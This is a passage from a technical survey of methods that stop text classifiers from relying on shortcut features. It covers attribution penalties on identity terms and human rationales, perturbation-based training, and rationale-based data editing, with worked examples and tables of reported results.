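Suppose a linear classifier has one genuine feature and one shortcut. Both equal 1 in every positive training text and −1 in every negative one, and the classifier fits these texts as long as the two weights add up to 2. The derivative of its score with respect to the shortcut is simply the shortcut's weight, $w_s$. With a ridge strength of 1 and a penalty on the score itself (simpler than one on log-probabilities), training minimises

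$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(w_g^2 + w_s^2\right) + \lambda w_s^2$$

where $w_g$ is the genuine feature's weight. The solution is $w_s = 1/(1+\lambda)$, and the genuine feature gets the rest of the 2. In a flipped positive text the shortcut is −1, so the score is $w_g - w_s$:

| Penalty weight λ | Genuine feature | Shortcut | Score of a normal positive text | Score of a flipped positive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
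| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 99 | 1.99 | 0.01 | 2 | 1.98 |

Without the penalty, the ridge term favours splitting the weight evenly between the two features, so they cancel out in a flipped text. With the penalty at λ = 9, the flipped text scores almost as high as a normal one, and the scores on the training texts stay the same.

The result is worse if there is a second, unmarked shortcut. With three features that always agree in training and no penalty, each gets a weight of 0.67, and a text in which only the unmarked shortcut flips scores 0.67. With λ at 9, the marked shortcut's weight falls to 0.05, but the weights of the genuine feature and the unmarked shortcut both rise to 0.97. Penalising one shortcut has made the classifier depend more on the other, and the same text now scores only 0.05.

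Ross and colleagues tried several versions of the gradient and got the best results with the gradient of the summed log-probabilities of all classes. With two classes, this makes the penalty proportional to $(1-2p)^2$, where p is the probability of either class. For the same shortcut weight, the penalty is about 24 times as large at a probability of 0.99 as at 0.60. The penalty in Attribution-Guided Masking instead almost disappears when the classifier is confident and correct.

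### How strong the penalty should be

Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the penalty and the cross-entropy are about equally large. They advise against the usual method of choosing λ by accuracy on held-out validation data, because validation data from the same source as the training data contains the same shortcut. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger penalty outweighed the cross-entropy so heavily that the network's predictions were no better than chance.

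One of these tests used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network's test accuracy was 55%, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Marking the squares as irrelevant eliminated this difference in accuracy.

Marks can also reduce the amount of training data a network needs. In the five-by-five-pixel pictures, where either of two rules was enough to classify a picture, Ross and colleagues marked everything except the corners as irrelevant. The network then reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 training pictures, compared with almost 10,000 without marks.

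Their one text dataset contains posts from a Christian and an atheist newsgroup. They did not mark any words in it, but trained a classifier, penalised the features with the largest gradients, trained a new classifier, and repeated the process. The most influential words changed each time but mostly remained plausible. Training accuracy mostly stayed high, but accuracy on test posts was unstable. Text of this kind contains several sets of words that fit the training labels, so a classifier penalised for using one set can still use the others.

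### Attributions for words

A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, but a word is either in a text or not. The gradient with respect to a word's embedding may therefore be close to zero even if removing the word would change the prediction.

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, avoided this with integrated gradients. This method starts from a blank input x′ and moves in a straight line to the real input x, averaging the gradient along the way:

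$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x' + t(x - x')\right)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

A token's attribution $a_i$ is the sum of these values over the numbers that represent it. The attributions of all the tokens add up to the classifier's output for the text minus its output for the blank input. Liu and Avci add $\lambda\sum a_i^2$ to the cross-entropy, summing only over a list of identity terms such as "gay" and "lesbian".

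The main drawback is cost. With 50 steps along the line, training took 30 minutes instead of one. With ten steps it took six.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, removed the word instead. Let s(x) be the classifier's score for "hate" minus its score for "not hate". Plain occlusion replaces a word with padding and records how much s changes. Sampling and occlusion, their preferred method, also replaces the neighbouring words with others drawn from a language model, and averages the change over many such samples:

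$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\left[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\right]$$

The loss adds $\alpha\sum \phi(w)^2$ over the group names in the text, where α sets the strength of the penalty. It averages a name's effect over contexts before squaring it, so the name can still affect the score in particular contexts, as it often needs to. Suppose a name raises the score by 3 beside hostile words and lowers it by 1 when any of three neutral alternatives replaces those words. If all four contexts are equally likely, the average is zero and so is the penalty. Plain occlusion would penalise all four effects, with an average squared change of 3.

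*Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) introduced contextual decomposition explanation penalisation (CDEP), which uses less memory than a gradient penalty. A gradient penalty requires differentiating a gradient, which more than doubles the memory needed. CDEP instead splits each layer's output into the part that comes from the marked features and the part that comes from everything else. This split needs only an ordinary pass through the network, and a developer can freeze the early layers and train only the last ones.

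Rieger and colleagues used rules to mark gender words in film reviews, but their most detailed comparison is on images of skin lesions. About half of the harmless lesions have a coloured patch beside them, and none of the cancerous ones do. On test images without patches, the F1 score rose from 0.56 with ordinary training to 0.61 with CDEP. Leaving out the training images with patches gave 0.59, so most of the gain did not require attribution. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues lowered the score to 0.46, though memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to run it with small batches and few settings.

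### Group names in toxicity and hate speech detection

Liu and Avci trained a convolutional network on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, 9.7% of them toxic. The network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. With the attribution penalty, the two probabilities were 14.1% and 14.4%.

For a larger test, they filled sentence templates, such as "Being … is wonderful" and "I hate …", with different identity terms. The table gives the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. It also gives a false-positive gap, which adds up the differences between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

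| Training | F1 on ordinary comments | AUC on templates | False-positive gap on templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 |
| Extra weight on comments with identity terms | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 |
| All identity terms replaced by one token | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 |
| Attribution penalty from the start | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 |
| Penalty added to a trained classifier | 0.720 | 0.925 | 0.00 |

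Replacing all the identity terms with one token makes the false-positive gap zero because the classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. The penalty did slightly better than replacement on AUC, which is more informative. Its advantage was clearer on real comments. With ordinary training, 5.7% of the comments that mention an identity term were toxic ones that the classifier missed, compared with 5.8% with the penalty and 8.1% with replacement.

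The penalty also changed how the network represented identity terms. Under ordinary training, the nearest neighbours of "gay" were swear words. With the penalty, the nearest was the padding token, which fills up short comments and carries no meaning. This correction is rather drastic, and Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier will ignore an identity term even when someone uses it as an insult. They give no results for groups missing from their list.

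Kennedy and colleagues worked with BERT and a harder test of context. Their training data were 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They took 25 group names from the words that a simple classifier relied on most, then collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing those names. They assumed that none of the articles was hate speech, apart from quotations, so every positive prediction counts as a false alarm. They repeated the experiment with sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, using ten of the names. The table gives averages over ten runs for BERT:

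| Training | Gab F1 | Gab recall | Accuracy on articles | Stormfront F1 | Accuracy on articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67.9 | 66.8 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Group names removed | 63.4 | 60.1 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Plain occlusion, α = 0.1 | 64.1 | 69.7 | 89.4 | 53.8 | 95.4 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 69.0 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| Sampling and occlusion, α = 1.0 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

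On the articles, the stronger penalty cut false alarms from 22% to 10%. A classifier that never predicts hate would score 100% on the articles, so this result is meaningful only because the F1 score on Gab fell just from 67.9 to 66.7, which is within the variation between runs. Removing the names from the text reduced false alarms on the articles just as much, but the classifier missed more hateful posts. After training on Stormfront, removing the names had almost no effect on false alarms, while the penalty still cut them by about 40%.

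Neither study has a random-token control. This matters less than it did for Attribution-Guided Masking, because both tests target the penalised words directly, and a penalty on random words seems unlikely to correct false alarms about group names in particular. I put more weight on the *New York Times* result than on the templates, because the articles were not written for the test.

The penalty makes BERT less sensitive to group names but does not teach it to connect one sentence with another. Kennedy and colleagues describe a Gab post that repeats a politician's insult about several countries in one sentence and endorses it in the next. A classifier has to connect the two sentences to recognise the prejudice.

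### Penalties based on human rationales

A list of group names covers one kind of shortcut. With human rationales, the penalty can cover every token that the annotator left unmarked. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared many versions of this approach, most of which also reward high attribution on the rationale. (This is a different Joshi from the one who studied necessary words such as "not".)

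They fine-tuned BigBird, a language model for long texts, on the short film reviews in SST and tested it on reviews from other sources. For a second task, they trained on sentence pairs from e-SNLI and tested on MNLI. Each loss compares the attributions, on a scale from 0 to 1, with targets of 1 for rationale tokens and 0 for the rest. The table gives accuracy for the reviews and F1 for MNLI. "Gradient" means the input multiplied by its gradient, and "attention" means the attention weights in the last layer.

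| Loss and attribution method | SST | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 46.2 |
| Absolute error, gradient | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 52.4 |
| Squared error, gradient | 94.3 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 90.0 | 54.2 |
| Order Loss, gradient | 94.4 | 89.5 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 55.3 |
| Absolute error, attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 50.3 |
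| Order Loss, attention | 94.9 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 50.7 |

On SST, the choice of loss made almost no difference, so a developer could not have picked the best one from ordinary test results. Absolute error worked best for sentiment on new sources, but no loss was consistently best for sentence pairs. Order Loss, which only requires rationale words to rank above the others, came last on the new review sources with gradients and first on MNLI.

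Joshi, Chan and colleagues suggest that absolute error suits sentiment because it balances strict and lenient supervision. The two losses also differ in their gradients. The derivative of squared error shrinks with the error, so a token with an attribution of 0.1 is pushed down only a ninth as hard as one with 0.9. Absolute error pushes both down equally, so it keeps suppressing the many tokens that each have a little influence. Whether this difference explains the results is untested.

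The gains on new sources look large, but each setting had only three runs and the ordinary classifier's results varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.8 points on the long film reviews. For absolute error with gradients, the gains on all three review sources are about one and a half standard errors, although Joshi, Chan and colleagues call this combination's improvements significant. The gain on MNLI with Order Loss is closer to three standard errors.

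These are also averages over whole test sets, which do not show whether the classifier dropped a shortcut. Contrast sets, which combine test texts with slightly edited versions that differ in meaning, come closer to showing this. A classifier gets credit only if it is right about the original and all its edits. With absolute error and gradients, this consistency score rose from 73.9% to 81.5% on IMDb film reviews, but only from 16.8% to 17.5% on sentence pairs.

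The annotators' rationales may not have been very important. When Joshi, Chan and colleagues replaced them with general lists of sentiment words, accuracy on the three review sources stayed within half a point and contrast consistency was slightly higher, at 83.5%. The lists did worse on synthetic sentences that test specific language skills. Still, the annotators' marks seem to have helped on real reviews mostly by directing the classifier to sentiment words in general, which takes almost no effort with a list.

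### How many rationales are enough

Joshi, Chan and colleagues also varied the share of training reviews that came with rationales. They picked those reviews either at random or by choosing the ones where an ordinary classifier's attributions were most evenly spread. Averaged over the three new sources, accuracy was:

| Reviews with rationales | Chosen at random | Chosen by spread of attributions |
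|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 5% | 92.4% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 94.0% |

With both selection methods, using 50% of the rationales did worse than using 5%. This is strange, because if rationales help, ten times as many should not hurt. It casts doubt on the optimistic reading that 5% of the rationales, well chosen, are as good as all of them. Either three runs are too few to measure the effect, or partial annotation disturbs training in some way that nobody has identified.

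The same doubt applies to the comparison of annotation times. Crowdworkers needed 110 seconds to mark a rationale when they already knew the label, and 141 seconds to label a new review. Joshi, Chan and colleagues started from 1,000 labelled reviews and found that half an hour of marking rationales improved accuracy on new sources about as much as 24 hours of labelling. That equates 16 rationales with 615 labels, and it seems unlikely that so few rationales could improve a classifier that much. On the contrast set, half an hour of rationales raised consistency by only 0.3 points. With 48 hours of annotation, new labels gave 77.1% and rationales 73.4%.

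None of this settles whether the classifier improved because it relied on the right words. *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* later examined that question.

### A zero gradient at the training texts

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so reducing it on the training texts reduces it on all texts. Neural networks are not linear, and Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a network can have zero gradient with respect to a shortcut at every training point and still depend on the shortcut elsewhere.

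A small example makes the problem concrete. Let s be 1 if a review contains "performances" and 0 if it does not, and suppose the word contributes

$$c(s) = 3s^2 - 2s^3$$

to the score for "positive". The derivative, $6s - 6s^2$, is zero at both 0 and 1. Every real review has one of those two values, so a gradient penalty finds nothing to penalise. Yet adding the word raises the score by a full point.

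Heo and colleagues prove a more general result for a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to whole functions and favours smooth ones. They give it one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature, and require the derivative with respect to the irrelevant one to be zero at each training point. They then show that changing the irrelevant feature can still change the output by at least an amount proportional to the size of the change. The amount is also proportional to how quickly the model allows the function to bend. The penalty therefore works everywhere only if the function is very smooth. (The proof uses an approximation for points whose irrelevant feature is far from its training values.)

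A drawback of smoothness is that developers usually cannot impose it on one feature at a time. In a neural network, they usually strengthen the ridge term, which also restricts how the network uses the relevant features. In a small test with two features, Heo and colleagues found that a network trained with the gradient penalty had a boundary that ran in the right direction at each training point but curved between points. Strong ridge regularisation straightened it.

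A network can also reduce the penalty by becoming less sensitive to its whole input. On images of digits beside an irrelevant decoy, the gradient penalty reduced the network's gradients on the decoy to a median of only 0.002. But these were still about a quarter as large as the gradients on the rest of the image, so the network had become insensitive to the digits as well. Losses that divide each attribution by the total, like those of Huang and colleagues, can't be reduced this way.

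The objection may apply only partly to text. Integrated gradients and occlusion compare the text with and without the word, so both would detect the example above and report an attribution of 1. This may partly explain why the penalties on group names worked. But the classifier could still react differently to a name in contexts that never occurred in training, and Heo and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to other attribution methods. In their digit test, the model trained with a penalty on integrated gradients reached only 26.7% accuracy, compared with 72.5% with the plain gradient penalty.

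### Training on perturbed features

Heo and colleagues' remedy is to change the irrelevant features during training and require the right label anyway. Their loss is

$$\ell\left(f(x), y\right) + \alpha \max_{|\epsilon_d| \le \kappa} \ell\left(f(x + \epsilon \odot m), y\right)$$

where ℓ is the ordinary loss and the mask m is 1 for irrelevant features and 0 for the others, so that the perturbation ε affects only irrelevant ones. The limit κ sets how large it can be. One version searches for the most damaging perturbation, and another calculates an upper bound on the damage, which is feasible only for small networks. A simpler version adds random noise and averages the loss.

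Their second theorem bounds how much the output can change when the irrelevant feature changes. The bound depends on coverage, meaning how far any possible input is from one on which training has achieved a low loss. If perturbations cover the whole range of the irrelevant feature, the bound is zero even if the function is not especially smooth.

Apart from the small test with two features, all of Heo and colleagues' experiments use images, including those in the appendix. The table gives accuracy on the worst group for digits with decoys, plant leaves on distracting backgrounds, and the skin lesions with coloured patches:

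| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% |
| CDEP | 10.0% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Random noise | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% |
| Most damaging perturbation | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Most damaging perturbation and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% |

Searching for damaging perturbations beat the gradient penalty on all three datasets, and on the digits, combining the two did far better than either alone. But the search took seven times as long as ordinary training on the skin lesions, compared with 2.3 times for the gradient penalty. CDEP did much worse than Rieger and colleagues' results would suggest, which Heo and colleagues attribute to using a smaller network without pretraining. Rankings of these methods do not carry over well from one setup to another.

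The worst-group figures also leave out a trade-off in the skin-lesion results. The gradient penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without patches from 55.9% to 67.1%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 63.2%. The results varied a lot between runs, but a doctor would not want to miss more cancers in exchange for that improvement.

Perturbations work less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts a number y. Each of D irrelevant features equals y exactly in training. The one relevant feature equals y plus some noise, with a variance of 1/K. Training adds noise with a variance of 1 to the irrelevant features, which gives the relevant feature a weight of

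$$w_{\text{relevant}} = \frac{K}{K + D}$$

and each irrelevant feature a weight of 1/(K + D). With K at 10, and a test case where the relevant feature is 1 and all the irrelevant ones are −1, the results are:

| Irrelevant features | Weight of the relevant feature | Combined weight of the irrelevant features | Output when the irrelevant features flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.82 |
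| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 17 | 0.37 | 0.63 | −0.26 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.90 | −0.80 |

A single noisy copy of the answer is unreliable, but when the model averages 90 copies, most of the noise cancels out. The output already has the wrong sign in the third row, which corresponds to the 20-token review with a three-token rationale.

This could be a serious problem for text, where most tokens are irrelevant. However, the calculation assumes that every irrelevant feature predicts the answer perfectly, and words like "were" and "the" predict very little. The severity depends on how many shortcuts tend to occur together in a text, which is usually much smaller than the number of unmarked tokens. Stronger noise also helps. With 90 irrelevant features, increasing the noise variance 100 times would raise the relevant feature's weight from 0.10 to 0.92. Text allows the strongest possible perturbation,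 since an edit can replace a word completely.

The gradient penalty has the same weakness in this example. For a linear model with squared error, adding noise to a feature has exactly the same average effect as penalising its squared weight. A gradient penalty of matching strength would therefore produce the same table.

### Better explanations and unchanged behaviour

An attribution penalty trains the model to have better-looking attributions, so better attributions afterwards are weak evidence that it makes decisions differently. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) used images to test how often better attributions and changed decisions go together. They placed items of clothing on photographic backgrounds and planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured patch in the corner, a type of background, or a colour tint over the whole image. The shortcut matched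 the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, and was random in the main test.

They compared two attribution penalties with a much simpler use of the same masks: also training the network on copies of the images that show only the clothing. The better attribution penalty increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points. Training on clothing-only copies raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points, but improved the attributions only modestly.

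To find out what the networks relied on, Dembinsky and colleagues also tested them on images that contained only the clothing or only the shortcut. Training on clothing-only copies most reliably shifted the networks towards using the clothing, especially for patches and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains in the copies. Style shortcuts in text, such as formal language, pose a similar problem.

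Penalising plain gradients improved other gradient-based attributions about as much as the plain gradients themselves, but the improvements were weaker and less consistent when measured with occlusion, LIME and SHAP. A developer who penalises one kind of attribution should therefore check the result with a different kind or, better, with a flipped test set.

An accurate explanation does not show that a network has stopped using a shortcut. An explanation that highlights the coloured patch may be accurate for a network that relies on the patch. Dembinsky and colleagues measured the accuracy of explanations by altering pixels in order of their attribution and recording when the prediction changed. When the background matched the class 95% of the time, training on clothing-only copies made the network more reliant on the clothing and more accurate with random backgrounds, but the explanations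 from all six methods became less accurate.

The study may understate what attribution penalties can do. In one of the two cases, the penalty term was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the cross-entropy, although Ross and colleagues recommend making them about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small penalties changed the attributions and larger ones added little. They also used only plain gradients in training, the kind of attribution to which Heo and colleagues' objection best applies. Liu and Avci and Kennedy and colleagues used other kinds and judged their classifiers by predictions rather than explanations, so their reductions in false alarms are real changes in behaviour, though only for the names on their lists.

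## Training on texts whose irrelevant tokens have been changed

A developer can edit the training texts instead of penalising attributions. Researchers have done this in two opposite ways. One is to delete the words that justify the label and require the classifier to be less confident about the remaining text. The other is to change the irrelevant words and keep the label.

### Deleting the reason

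Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, used film reviews in which an annotator had marked an average of 8.55 rationales per review. For each rationale, they made a contrast document, a copy of the review without that passage. The copy still contains all the other rationales, so a positive review usually stays positive. They therefore did not give the copy the opposite label, and only required the classifier to be more confident about the original than about the copy.

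Their classifier was a support vector machine, which looks for the smallest weights that put every training text on the correct side of a boundary by a fixed margin. Let $x_i$ be a review, represented by the words it contains, $y_i$ its label (+1 or −1), and $v_{ij}$ the copy without rationale j. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i + C_{\text{contrast}}\sum_{i,j}\xi_{ij}$$

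subject to

$$y_i\, w\cdot x_i \ge 1-\xi_i, \qquad y_i\, w\cdot(x_i - v_{ij}) \ge \mu(1-\xi_{ij})$$

The first is the usual soft-margin constraint. The second requires the original to score higher than the copy by a margin of μ. The nonnegative slack variables ξ allow violations, which are penalized with weights C and $C_{\text{contrast}}$.

The difference $x_i - v_{ij}$ contains only the deleted words, so for a classifier that adds up word weights, the second constraint requires the weights of each rationale to add up to at least μ in favour of the label. It does not limit the weights of the other words, which lose influence only indirectly, because the rationale now supplies more of the score that the first constraint requires.

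With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. The gain was statistically significant, but the test set had only 200 reviews, so it amounts to about seven more reviews classified correctly. Marking rationales in half of the training reviews was enough to reach 91.7%.

Most annotators took roughly twice as long to mark rationales and a label as to give the label alone, so 800 reviews with rationales take about as long to annotate as 1,600 without. The 800 reviews with rationales gave an accuracy of 89.3% and the 1,600 without gave 88.5%, a difference of one or two test reviews.

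Zaidan and colleagues also trained one ordinary classifier on reviews without their rationales and another on the rationales alone. Both did worse than a classifier trained on whole reviews, and the one trained on rationales alone did worst. The text outside the rationales was clearly useful, and their method lets the classifier keep using it. But the test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the experiment does not show whether the classifier relied less on shortcuts.

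### Keeping the label and editing the rest

CAIPI, the system by Teso and Kersting, in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, uses the opposite construction. It starts with a few labelled texts and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and repeats these steps:

1. Train the classifier on the labelled texts.
2. Pick an informative text from the pool, typically one about which the classifier is uncertain.
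3. Predict its label and use LIME to find the words that contributed most.
4. Show the user the text, the prediction and those words.
5. If the prediction is wrong, the user corrects the label. If it is right but some of the words are irrelevant, the user marks them. If both are right, the user does nothing.
6. For each marked word, add c copies of the text with that word changed and the label kept. Add the original as well, and start again.

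If c is 3, a user who marks two words therefore produces six copies. The program can randomise the marked word, replace it with an alternative, or take a replacement from another training text of the same class.

The second step, which picks texts the classifier is uncertain about, may make the method less effective. A classifier tends to be confident about texts in which a shortcut agrees with the label, so this rule will often skip the reviews where the user could notice the shortcut. Teso and Kersting use the rule to reduce the number of labels needed, rather than to find shortcuts.

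### One review in both constructions

In the review "The performances were excellent", the rationale is "excellent", and the user marks "performances" as irrelevant. Zaidan and colleagues' method removes the rationale to produce the contrast document "The performances were", which the classifier must score as less positive than the original. CAIPI replaces the marked word to produce copies such as "The costumes were excellent", which the classifier must still label positive.

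The effect on the weights is easy to calculate for a hard-margin support vector machine trained on this review alone. The calculation leaves out "the" and "were", which would occur under both labels in a real dataset.

| Training material | Weight of "excellent" | Weight of "performances" |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plus contrast document, μ = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Plus one copy with "costumes" | 0.67 | 0.33 |
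| Plus five copies with five different words | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| Plus one copy with "performances" deleted | 1.00 | 0 |

The contrast document changes nothing when μ is 0.5 or below, and removes all the weight from "performances" when μ is 1. For CAIPI, each additional copy helps less than the one before. Deleting the word works better here than replacing it, because the replacement word can take over part of the score. In the third row, "costumes" also gets a weight of 0.33, and in the fourth, each of the five new words gets 0.14.

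Teso and Kersting found similarly diminishing returns in an experiment on images of clothing. Each image had a small patch whose shade revealed the class in training but was random in the test. Test accuracy was 48.2% without corrections, 82.1% with one copy per image, 85.1% with three and 85.8% with five. Ross and colleagues' gradient penalty reached 85.3%.

The effect of edited copies also depends on the type of classifier. In a repeat of Ross and colleagues' experiment with two competing rules for coloured pictures, the copies had little effect on a support vector machine with the usual penalty on squared weights, which tends to spread weight over many features. With a penalty that favours using few features, the copies steered the classifier towards whichever rule the simulated user had chosen.

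### CAIPI's experiment on text

The text experiment is much weaker evidence for edited copies. Teso and Kersting trained a logistic regression to distinguish posts in an atheist newsgroup from posts in a Christian one. A program simulated the user and marked every irrelevant word that LIME returned. They used automatic feature selection to pick about a fifth of the words as relevant and counted the rest as irrelevant.

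With corrections, the words LIME returned matched the relevant words better throughout the experiment. But Teso and Kersting adapted Zaidan and colleagues' contrast method to the wrongly used words instead of using copies with changed words. They did this to show that CAIPI can work with different kinds of feedback. Feature selection also favours words that predict the label in the data, so it may well have counted some shortcuts as relevant. The experiment therefore shows that corrections can move a classifier towards a chosen set of words, but not that edited texts make a classifier stop using a shortcut.

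### Editing fifty reviews

In *A Rationale-Centric Framework for Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2022) tested label-preserving edits on text. They started with only 50 film reviews, half of them positive. Annotators marked the rationales, and a language model replaced 5% of the remaining words with others that fitted the context. The researchers made seven edited copies of each review and trained RoBERTa on the originals and copies, 400 texts in all.

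The annotators had to mark a phrase like "not great" as a whole, which keeps the language model from replacing the "not".

A second procedure resembles CAIPI. It finds the phrases that the trained classifier relies on and asks people to check them. The program replaces all the phrases that people reject. If the classifier has overlooked a good reason, the program adds the sentence containing it as a new training text, with the label of the whole review. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs:

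| Training set | Film reviews | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 reviews | 88.6% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 91.5% | 89.6% |
| 50 reviews and unchanged copies | 86.7% | 74.4% | 77.3% | 89.6% | 89.2% |
| 50 reviews and copies with any words replaced | 89.7% | 79.2% | 78.9% | 91.9% | 89.7% |
| 50 reviews and copies with non-rationale words replaced | 90.2% | 80.5% | 81.3% | 93.0% | 90.1% |
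| 100 reviews and 700 texts from human corrections | 90.8% | 80.3% | 82.4% | 93.2% | 90.5% |
| 1,707 reviews | 93.2% | 71.2% | 80.2% | 93.7% | 90.3% |

The third row is close to a random-token control. Protecting the rationales gave higher accuracy on all five test sets, but the runs varied so much that no difference exceeded about one and a half standard errors. The two kinds of copies were also very similar, because the annotators marked about six rationales per review, each at most three words long, so random replacement mostly changed words outside the rationales.

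Lu and colleagues stress that their method beats training on all 1,707 reviews when tested on several of the other sources. On tweets, most of that advantage comes from the small training set rather than the edits, since training on 50 unedited reviews already beats training on the full set by six points.

Lu and colleagues also trained a classifier on 100 uncorrected reviews, which is the right baseline for the human corrections. The corrections raised accuracy over that baseline by 0.7 to 2.2 points across the five test sets. The share of the classifier's sensitivity that fell on words outside the rationales was 43% with the corrections, compared with 57% for the classifier trained on 50 reviews. That share is closer to a measure of shortcut reliance than accuracy is, but Lu and colleagues used the same attribution method to choose the corrections and to measure the result. They did not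 run a swap test or use a flipped test set.

### Training an extractor to skip inserted sentences

A developer can also insert irrelevant text, so that no one has to mark which tokens are irrelevant because the developer already knows. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) did this in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* with two-stage classifiers. These work like A2R, with an extractor that selects sentences and a second model that predicts the label from those sentences alone.

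During training they inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each text and added a loss that penalised the extractor for selecting them. The test used more misleading sentences. In FEVER, a dataset for checking claims against a passage, a program altered the claim and added the result to the passage. For the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married", it added "Jason Bourne was unmarried". MultiRC, the other dataset, asks whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost when the passage contained such a sentence:

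| Model | FEVER, ordinary training | FEVER, trained to skip | MultiRC, ordinary training | MultiRC, trained to skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor | 5.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Extractor trained on human rationales | 8.8 | 3.9 | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Whole-text classifier trained on human rationales | 14.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 | 4.5 |

On FEVER, the training almost eliminated the extractor's loss, although the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the claims. The extractor selected the right evidence and left out the misleading sentence in 65% of passages, up from 32%. The whole-text classifier benefited much less. It learned to mark inserted sentences as irrelevant in a separate output, but it could still use them for its prediction.

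Training the extractor on human rationales made it more vulnerable to attack. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) explain in *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* that both the right evidence and the misleading sentence resemble the claim or question in these datasets, so an extractor trained only on human rationales selects both. In their tests, such extractors let through between 60% and 92% of the inserted tokens.

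Zhang and colleagues also separated the effect of the altered texts from the effect of the token labels. BERT's accuracy on FEVER passages with a misleading sentence was 78.9% after ordinary training and 84.8% when the training data included such passages. A two-stage version of BERT, whose extractor also learned which tokens to skip, reached 87.7%. Across three datasets and two language models, the extractor added an average of 2.4 points. Training a standard classifier on ten times as many altered texts usually did not improve it further. The comparison somewhat favours the extractor, since the two-stage version contains two copies of BERT. Zhang and colleagues also used the same kind of insertion in training and testing, and acknowledge that they did not test other kinds.

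These results are only indirect evidence about shortcuts in the training data. A shortcut helps a classifier fit the training labels, but a random Wikipedia sentence does not correlate with any label, so the classifier can ignore it and fit the labels just as well.

### Divergence Based Regularization

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, mask words and compare the classifier's predictions before and after. Their method, Divergence Based Regularization, needs no human marks. They first fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way and use integrated gradients to find the three tokens in each text that contribute most to the correct label. Then they train a new classifier on the original texts and on copies in which a mask symbol replaces those tokens. The loss is

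$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\text{JSD}(p, q)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the cross-entropy on the original text, and p and q are the predicted probabilities for the original and the masked copy. λ was 1.5 or 3, depending on the task. The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{m_k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k \ln\frac{q_k}{m_k}, \qquad m_k = \frac{p_k+q_k}{2}$$

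which is zero when the two predictions are the same. If masking lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.9 to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.10. If it lowers it only to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.01. Training can reduce this term in two ways. The classifier can learn to find the answer in the remaining words, or it can become less confident about the original.

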